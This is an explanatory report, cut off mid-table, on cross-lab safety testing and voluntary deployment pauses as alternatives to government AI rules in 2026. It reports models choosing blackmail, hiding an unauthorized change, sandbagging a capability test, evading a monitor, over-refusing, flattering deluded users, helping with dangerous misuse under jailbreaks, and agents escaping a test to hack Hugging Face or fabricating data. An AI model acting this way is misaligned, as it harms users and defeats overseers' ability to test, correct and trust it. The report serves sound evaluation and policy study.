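# Cross-lab testing and voluntary deployment pauses as substitutes for government AI rules

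## What is being proposed, and how much of it leaves the state out

Cross-lab testing is when one AI developer tests the safety of a competitor's model. A deployment pause is when a developer chooses to withhold a model from users or withdraw it, though development may continue. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of several large AI companies proposed arrangements that use one or both. Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, proposed the smallest role for government. Competitors would examine each other's new models and warn of any dangers, and public authorities would act only if a developer ignored the warning.

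Cross-lab testing and voluntary deployment pauses are forms of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. The main alternative is rules set in advance, which are binding duties that public authorities enact before the conduct or harm they address occurs. A scheme can also combine private rules with a government backstop, which is state power used only when the private arrangements have failed. The 2026 proposals differ mostly in which of these approaches they rely on, and how soon.

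### How a model reaches the public, and where a pause can fall

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and a frontier developer (often called a "frontier lab" by the companies themselves) is an organisation that builds one. The American companies Musk names are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Any rule would have to define who belongs to the group, which is harder than naming examples. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposes using test scores. A standards body would choose benchmarks and keep updating them, and any organisation whose model clears the thresholds would count as a frontier lab, whatever its country. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be excluded.

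A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. The developer then trains the model further on tasks and feedback so that it can follow instructions and carry out work. Well before public release, the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or to help with research on the next one. They also put it through safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves dangerously. Developers often release a model in steps, first to a few selected customers and later to everyone else. After release, a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

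A pause can fall at any of these points, and there were examples of most of them in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security incident in July had forced the company to pause its own model training. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* noted that Anthropic at first refused to release its Mythos model to the public because it was skilled at finding security holes in software. Two other cases came later in a model's life, and in those the US government pushed for the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access, because officials had judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to earlier restrictions on Anthropic. Under those restrictions,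 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had gone entirely offline for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Only the first of these was a training pause, which stops the process that makes a model more capable. The others were deployment pauses. The difference matters a good deal for what a scheme can achieve, and people do not always mean the same thing by "pacing". The Observer opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing deployment alone. Under its proposal, research, chip-making and data-centre construction would continue at full speed, with a barrier between the laboratory and the market like the one that keeps untested drugs out of pharmacies.

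The comparison with drugs is limited because drugs do their harm once people take them, while an AI model can do harm when it is still inside the company. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A rule about public release would not have covered that test.

### Musk's proposal in July and in September

Musk set out the first version in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, which the magazine recorded on 20 July 2026 and published three days later. He wanted the leading AI companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he also wanted them to give competitors access to a new model a week or two before its release, so that they could "keep each other honest".

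Government would step in last. According to a Reuters report on the interview, carried by CNA, Musk said the state would act when a company failed to address serious concerns. Quiroz-Gutierrez's version is slightly different, with the state acting if the company is not working to address the problem. This wording is easier for a developer to satisfy, since a company could release its model on schedule while still working on a fix and avoid government intervention.

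Musk gave the second version on 14 September, speaking remotely to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and this time he described the testing itself. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, drawing on CNBC's coverage, reported that he said the companies should let competitors run a test harness on their models, which is software that puts a model through a set of tests and records the results. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the leading Chinese companies.

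Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* quotes remarks proposing that each company run its safety tests on all the others' models, so there would be no single shared harness. With eight or nine participants, every new model would face seven or eight outside sets of tests, all of which would have to fit into a week or two if the July timetable still applied. Companies would also get warnings about the same model from several sources, with no common standard for comparing them.

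Musk's two main reasons for doing it this way were expertise and speed. He told *The Economist* that an official who lacks deep technical understanding and does not work at the frontier would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. Asked when the system should start, he answered "immediately", and he thought even six months was a long delay given how often companies announce advances. In September he repeated that the companies could begin without waiting for a new regulator, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. He conceded that the method was imperfect, but said it would have a "dramatically" higher chance of finding problems than developers testing their own models.

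The argument from expertise is reasonable. Testers need to understand frontier models, which is a case for hiring people who understand them and giving those people enough computing power, but rival labs are only one place to find them. Hassabis starts from the same need and proposes a standards body with industry funding and specialist staff. Rival labs already exist, while a new body would have to be set up, so the case for cross-lab testing in particular depends more on speed than on expertise.

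Neither version, as reported, specifies what a developer should do after a competitor raises a serious concern. Musk set no threshold for such a concern, gave nobody the power to decide whether one had arisen, and did not ask companies to promise to delay a release while they argued about it. Under this plan, a deployment pause after a bad test result would depend on the developer's own judgement, its wish to avoid embarrassment, or, in the end, the government.

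The plan has not moved quickly so far. In mid-September, nearly two months after the interview, xAI's competitors had not agreed to it. Musk said so himself, according to La Tercera, and the Romanian news site Digi24 reported the same. OpenAI and Anthropic did make commitments that month, but to a different arrangement, in which outsiders do the testing instead of competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five principles for legislation, and testing by competitors is not one of the headings.

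### What the companies already share

Part of Musk's plan has a predecessor in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July 2026 that they do not share unreleased models with one another. xAI is not a member.

Four of the five American companies on Musk's list thus already have a channel for the kind of conversation he wants every few weeks. The exception is his own company, xAI. The regular call would modestly extend the Forum to xAI and some Chinese companies. Early access would be a bigger change, because each company would have to let its closest competitors work with a product before its customers have seen it.

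Including Chinese companies is a further departure, and probably the hardest part. Digi24 reported that Musk thought China would likely agree, but he offered no sign that any Chinese company had. Beijing was suspicious of the wider debate, and Observer describes Chinese concern that American calls for slower development were a coordinated effort to stop China from catching up. Mutual testing might ease that suspicion, since Chinese companies would examine American models too, but it would also give early access to competitors that American policy tries to hold back with export controls.

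### Plans that give the state a larger part

Hassabis published his framework in July 2026, a few days before Musk's interview. He proposes a standards body modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The American brokerage industry funds FINRA, which oversees brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the new body's money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, the part of the field that publishes its models for others to use.

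At first, frontier labs would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for behaviour such as deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would initially help design the tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret from developers so that nobody could tune a model to pass. Once the method had proved itself, Hassabis would require frontier models to pass before companies could deploy them in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs, which would affect training as well as deployment.

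Hassabis's plan begins with voluntary testing and ends in a licence requirement. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. The choice of the SEC's model is also legally significant because, according to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The White House was soon reviewing a proposal on the same template, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* records that Musk called Hassabis's framework "a good starting point for discussions", so his preference for peer review did not rule out a public body.

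In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter does not ask for a pause or include a testing scheme.

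Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* lists xAI among the signatories' employers. Comments published in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show that the signatories disagreed about the role of the state, so a signature alone does not indicate support for regulation or for leaving the matter to companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the governance tools would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response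 in a crisis.

Amodei then published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. This goes further than the delay before release that Observer's writer has in mind, because it would also slow development.

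The essay proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. In the third, the United States and other democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China.

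The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the agreements Amodei has in mind, from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to obtain, and a "speed limit" on models that build improved versions of themselves would be harder still. The hardest would be a deal to limit the overall rate of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that, without such deals, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

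Amodei writes that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method because it also covers those "who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Musk's plan does not solve this problem, because a voluntary scheme binds only the companies willing to join, which need rules least. The magazine argues that regulation would strangle new companies and protect large ones like Anthropic. That objection applies at least as strongly to a private group of incumbents that test each other.

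| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers restraint | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2026 | Competitors, with a week or two of early access | A competitor flags a problem; no set threshold | Acts only if the developer fails to address it |
| Musk, September 2026 | Each company's test harness, on every other company's model, Chinese companies included | A competitor raises the alarm; no set threshold | Nothing at the start; no new regulator needed |
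| Hassabis, July 2026 | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Failing the review, once it is compulsory; a coordinated slowdown if the risk is grave | Oversees the body; keeps failing models off the US market |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified; it asks for the means to slow down | Supports an international effort to build those means |
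| Amodei, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators from outside the industry | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Requires evaluators, supports coordination, negotiates abroad |

### Whether the companies need to wait

Amodei's essay drew broad public support, but there was less agreement on its substance. Berkowitz recounts that within nine hours Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis had said that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work. According to 凤凰网, Musk later made clear that he shared Amodei's view of the danger but did not accept the whole programme of slowdown and regulation.

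Altman's position lies between the two. He said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. But he added that the company did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety, or for an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, the Los Angeles Times reported. He is plainly right that a company acting alone can admit outside testers or delay its own model immediately. His remark applies less clearly to a coordinated pause, in which several developers hold back under a shared rule, and for which Amodei expects to need the government. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that if they did not, people would know that they had only wanted regulation that favoured them.

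Amodei has since moved further towards legislation. In his November essay, he asks for a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of frontier development. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such a law. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei means these five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad override of other rules.

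The Trump administration leaned towards leaving AI safety to the companies. In June the president signed an executive order asking developers to give the government oversight of unreleased models voluntarily, and in September he called fears about AI a hoax. Kevin Hassett, the director of his National Economic Council, said that the private sector was the right place to deal with such concerns, and that the government would use law enforcement when necessary to make companies behave responsibly, La Tercera reported. Yet the administration had spent part of the summer restricting frontier models, with few rules and little transparency, according to Fortune. Musk's plan depends on the government acting when a developer ignores a warning. The US government was able to act, but developers could not tell from its conduct in 2026 which warnings would lead it to do so.

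## How one developer tests another developer's model

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models once, in June and early July 2025. Each company ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) gives the results of Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) gives the results of its own. Newer models have since overtaken all six that were tested, so the scores are out of date, but the procedure is still the closest thing to a working example of what Musk wants.

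### From choosing a model to publishing the results

The tester and the developer first have to agree on which version to test. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI chose models that were already on sale. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it considered a fair sample of OpenAI's most widely used models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Musk wants competitors to see a model a week or two before its release, when the developer may still be changing it. A developer could then submit a well-behaved version and sell a different one, or submit several and publicise the best result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing a similar practice with performance scores, in which one frontier developer tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A pre-release scheme would need a rule that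 developers release the same version they submit for testing, and a way to check that they do.

The next choice is how the tester will access the model. In 2025 both companies used a public API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Each model stayed on its developer's computers. However, Anthropic could not test o3-pro, then OpenAI's top reasoning model, because it did not work with the type of interface that Anthropic's tools supported best.

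The companies also have to decide whether to leave the safety filters on during testing. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they usually add separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some of these filters for the other. Otherwise a filter might have stopped a request before the model could respond, and the tester would have learned nothing about the model. But the results apply to the model rather than the product, and Bowman and colleagues warned that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT. Deciding whether to hold back a release requires testing with the filters on, to show what an ordinary user could obtain, and with them off, to show what could happen if somebody got around them.

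Each company then ran its own in-house tests with few changes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) instead describes cross-lab testing as the joint development and use of standardised evaluations. Felstead expects this to make testing more consistent and to catch blind spots that a single lab would miss. The 2025 exercise helped only with the blind spots. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests in areas outside its own usual benchmarks, such as whistleblowing by models, but neither company thought its scores allowed a precise comparison.

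Finally, the companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance that either had misunderstood how to use the other's models. They published more than six weeks after testing ended. The delay did no harm because the models were already on sale, but it is several times longer than the whole period Musk allows.

### What outsiders can see through an interface

A tester with API access can observe a model's behaviour, such as whether it will help plan an attack, gives in after repeated requests, or can complete a hacking task. The tester cannot see what the developer trained the model on or how the model behaved during training.

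Reasoning traces are an intermediate case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show this text to outsiders or keep it private. In 2025, Anthropic could not use any evaluation that relied on OpenAI's private reasoning text, while OpenAI's report included long extracts from Claude's. In one test, the tester confronted a model that had used a loophole to get around a fixed limit on computing power. In its trace, Claude Opus 4 planned to stress the technical details and avoid admitting that it had made an unauthorised change. A tester who saw only the answer might have taken it for an honest explanation.

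Some tests need the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. With a copy, a tester can examine the model's internal activity, alter it to see how the model's behaviour changes, and repeat a test offline under identical conditions. Trask and colleagues note that outside evaluators struggle to get frontier weights, which take a huge investment to produce and may have dangerous uses. Those who do get them tend to have close ties to the developer, for instance as employees.

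Broader internal access covers the developer's records and staff as well as the model. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and details of monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. They can also talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, so it can judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model working covertly against its developers. An API provides none of this access. The four evaluators are research organisations, and OpenAI would have obvious reasons to refuse the same access to a competitor such as xAI.

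| Access | What a tester can learn | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API with filters on | What an ordinary customer could obtain | How the model behaves if someone bypasses the filters |
| API with filters relaxed | How the model itself responds to harmful or difficult requests | Reasons for its behaviour, unless the developer shows the reasoning text |
| Reasoning traces | Plans, doubts and signs that the model recognises a test | Anything the model does not write down |
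| Model weights | Internal activity, and exact repetition of tests | How the developer trained, monitored and used the model |
| Internal records and staff | Training data, past incidents and whether safeguards worked | Whatever the developer did not record or chooses to withhold |

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that Bowman's team gave about 250 short descriptions of situations to explore. The auditor played the user, invented files and tools, and wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a business customer can give a model). The main scores were averages over around 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 graded the transcripts, in nearly all cases with no indication of which model it was judging.

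The models differed most clearly on misuse. When the system prompt encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear materials on the dark web, plan terrorist attacks or develop spyware. The auditor sometimes had to retry or offer a flimsy excuse, but a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 helped with many of the same requests but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious, although o3 also refused some harmless requests. Bowman and colleagues gave o3 high scores for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of their extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

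Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. In the worst conversations, models encouraged users who appeared to have delusions. This was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The model would usually suggest at first that the user seek help, then become more encouraging after the user ignored the advice. A test that scored only one answer to one question would have missed this change.

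Anthropic also used fictional workplaces in which a model could choose to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone. In a version adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. In another set of tasks, the model had to do an ordinary job while hiding a harmful side job from a monitoring model. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Bowman's team attributed most of the gap to its own software, which did not carry hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage.

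Running unfamiliar models in a competitor's test harness caused several problems. In the automated audits, Anthropic used a text format built for Claude instead of OpenAI's dedicated system for calling tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by announcing an action and then not taking it. The auditor also struggled to stage complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation, and the grader struggled to follow them, so Anthropic published no scores for those scenarios. The missing scores are a serious gap because deception is one of the most important things for a pre-release test to measure.

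Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, where an aligned model is one that behaves as its developers intend. They found concerning behaviour in every model but no egregious misalignment. The ranking depended partly on the method. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an auditor with no prepared scenarios, in 50 runs per model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's team was also somewhat reassured that the public had been using all these models for some time without major surprises, evidence that testers of an unreleased model would not have.

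### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI first tested how the models handled conflicting instructions. A model should generally put its developer's rules above a customer's instructions, and those above a user's request. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all received perfect scores. In longer conversations where the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions, the Claude models slightly outperformed o3. However, OpenAI's testers had found these conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have had weaknesses they never looked for.

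The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each, such as a translation into another language or a rephrasing as a question about history. The historical version worked best on Claude. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave detailed answers about effective ways of promoting racism once the question was about methods used in the past, while o3 and o4-mini did not.

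An automated grader scored the answers and made many mistakes. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. In one case, Opus 4 explained fair housing law to a landlord who wanted to discriminate and told him how to comply with it, and the grader marked this as a failure. Under Musk's plan, a competitor might have raised the alarm over that score. Before a competitor does so, someone has to read the transcripts, which takes time, and the developer needs to be able to check them too.

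The hallucination tests measured how often models invented facts when they had no access to the internet. Claude refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, so it made few false statements but was less useful. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers to questions about real people, but it also hallucinated more often. Which model is safer depends on how people use it, and a single safety score would not show this tradeoff.

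To test for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal through deception, OpenAI used 13 scenarios developed with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times. In one, the model could have a powerful tool only if it promised not to use it. In another, it had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim success. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates of scheming. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. Results varied so much between scenarios that a few could dominate the average. OpenAI found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's, and cautioned against broad conclusions.

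OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run overall, though it wanted more standardisation. Anthropic, however, said that close coordination required substantial logistical work and expertise in unfamiliar models. It expected exercises like this to remain a small part of its safety testing, and thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to expand. Musk's plan needs companies to be more enthusiastic than this, particularly as this exchange involved only two of them.

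### The second exchange that may not have happened

OpenAI and Anthropic considered testing each other's models again in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that they had come close to an agreement even before the summer's security incidents. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes terms similar to those of 2025, under which each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models. This time, the companies would also sign a legally binding contract and promise not to retain data from the tests.

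Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026) wrote on an investment site, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. As far as is publicly known, they have neither signed an agreement nor published a second set of results.

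Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). Such cooperation need not involve testing one another's models. Even the reported OpenAI–Anthropic contract would have covered only products already on sale, so it would have excluded the early access central to Musk's plan.

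### Trade secrets and copied answers

Developers worry that testers, even independent evaluators, will carry their secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described several precautions that companies and evaluators were discussing in October 2026. The developer's employees might watch evaluators work, and an evaluator inside one company might have to stay away from other companies until the evaluation ends. Neither precaution would do much when the tester is a competitor, whose staff will go back to building a rival product. Companies can also redact reports, but the information they consider secret may be what outsiders need to judge a risk.

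API access avoids much of this problem by keeping weights and source code with the developer. But the competitor still gets the model's answers, which it can use to train its own model. A promise not to keep test data, like the one in the reported 2026 contract, directly addresses this risk but is hard for outsiders to check.

Competing developers may have little trust in each other, as OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It reversed the decision in December. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the new agreement had stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Two hostile companies can therefore agree on terms of access,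 but these two took more than three months and had a commercial contract to save. The law also limits what competitors may share.

### Keeping the test questions secret

The tester also needs to keep its questions secret. When it tests a model through an API, the questions arrive on the developer's computers and may end up in the training data of a later model. That model's score would then reflect familiarity with the test. This can happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. If companies tested each other's models, each would be sending its best questions to the companies whose future models it wants to test. Contracts and promises not to log the questions help, but the tester has to trust the developer to keep them.

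In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a technical solution. Its account of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes a test in which the developer cannot see the questions and the tester cannot see the model's weights. The test runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it.

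One side starts the enclave, and the hardware produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software running there. Both sides check this fingerprint against the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the tester sends in its encrypted questions. Each side must approve the other's code before it runs. Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed side, and shuts down.

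The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a single processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The MLCommons questions covered dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only a public model and public data, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software for both trials.

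The protection was incomplete. Google's model relied on some proprietary code that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI had to accept the setup without inspecting everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the proof that the enclave was running the right software. The method normally depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. Here the cloud company was also the model's developer, which a direct competitor might find harder to accept than AVERI did.

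The method requires less than 5% extra computing, which is a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort, and they have not yet extended the method to the large groups of processors that the biggest models need. Both are problems for a plan that allows a week or two per model, though companies could negotiate standard terms once and reuse them.

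Double-blind testing would also help confirm which version a competitor had tested, because the software's fingerprint would change if someone altered it. But this kind of testing does not by itself stop a competitor from learning from the model's answers. AVERI's staff, for example, read the model's outputs to judge them. The enclave could release only total scores, but then the testers could not catch grading errors like those OpenAI found in 2025.

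### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make test results unrepresentative, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use. OpenAI saw evaluation awareness in both companies' models. In the scenario about the restricted tool, Claude Opus 4 noticed that the supervisor's conditions made little sense and wrote that this might be a test of decision-making under pressure. o3 concluded that an impossible programming requirement was probably a trap and that it should report the problem instead of cheating.

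Both responses were sensible, but they are hard to interpret. The model may always behave well in such situations, or it may have done so because it detected signs that it was being watched. In tests of dangerous abilities, a model can instead score below its actual ability. In another OpenAI scenario, the prompt told o3 that it was being tested and implied that a high score would cause it to lose some of its abilities. Its reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly on purpose. A competitor who saw only the low score might have underestimated the model's abilities.

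Reading the reasoning text can reveal both problems, which is a strong argument for giving testers access to it, but it is not a complete solution. OpenAI found o3's reasoning quite explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception while acting deceptively. Newer designs may be even harder to monitor. Mint gives the example of recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers.

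Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, so that fewer details reveal that they are tests. Competitors may help by bringing scenarios that the developer did not write. The best evidence comes from models doing real work. Developers have records of that work, and Apollo's access to flagged behaviour at OpenAI will cover some of it, but a competitor using an API has only its own tests.

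### Whether a week or two is enough

The 2025 exercise offers little support for Musk's timetable. Testing ran through June and into early July, even though the models were already public and both companies were willing. The work may not have needed that long, since neither company was rushing to meet a release date and much of the testing was fast. One of Anthropic's automated auditors finished each investigation in about half an hour, so 50 runs would take 25 hours in sequence and far less in parallel. If the software works and the questions are ready, a competitor could probably test a new model for familiar dangers within a week.

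Models that work for hours or days are harder to test. If a tester repeated OpenAI's scheming tests, with 13 scenarios and 100 runs of each, using tasks that took the model eight hours, the runs would total 10,400 hours. With 100 copies running at once, they would take a little over four days, which is feasible for a large AI company. But people would also have to review very long records, correct grading errors, and work out whether an odd result came from the model or from the test harness. If the developer changed the model in response, the tester would have to rerun at least some of the tests.

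Longer tests also become harder to interpret. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Testing agents that use tools and work with other agents involves more variables than testing conversations. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, called the results "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it was hard to learn much beyond the specific setting of a test. More time would help with some of this, but no amount of testing would cover every situation in which people will use a model.

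One or two weeks therefore seems long enough to check for known dangers but too short to study a new agent carefully. Starting earlier would allow more time, but the competitor would then be testing an unfinished model and learning about the product even further ahead of its launch.

### Dangers that arrive before the release date

Agents may act in unwanted ways during training, so some harm can happen before a competitor receives the model. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed that one agent tried to retrieve data with an exposed access key during training and made the data up when that failed. Another uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. OpenAI also said that its agents sometimes contacted colleagues on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to deal with bugs without explicit instructions.

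Developers use finished models internally before release, and the public product's safeguards may be missing there. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards for internal use. A competitor's test a week before release would come after training and much of this internal use.

Testing can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face in July showed. If several competitors ran hacking tests on a powerful new agent with its filters relaxed, each would need an environment that the agent could not escape. Trask and colleagues suggest that secure enclaves might eventually help, because a model that tampered with its surroundings would change the software's fingerprint and stop the test. They present this as speculation, and their pilot did not try it.

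An evaluator inside the company can look for these problems earlier. METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will analyse models during training. To do the same, a competitor would need access, months before release, to the parts of the business that developers guard most closely.

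## Who does the testing, and what they may publish

Musk wants competitors to do the testing. So far, government institutes in the United States and Britain, and research organisations invited by developers, have done most of the outside testing of frontier models. The three kinds of tester differ in what they can see, who pays them and what they may tell the public.

| | Competitor | Outside evaluator chosen by the developer | Government institute |
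|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Builds frontier models itself | Specialises in testing, with a small staff | Combines AI testing with national security expertise |
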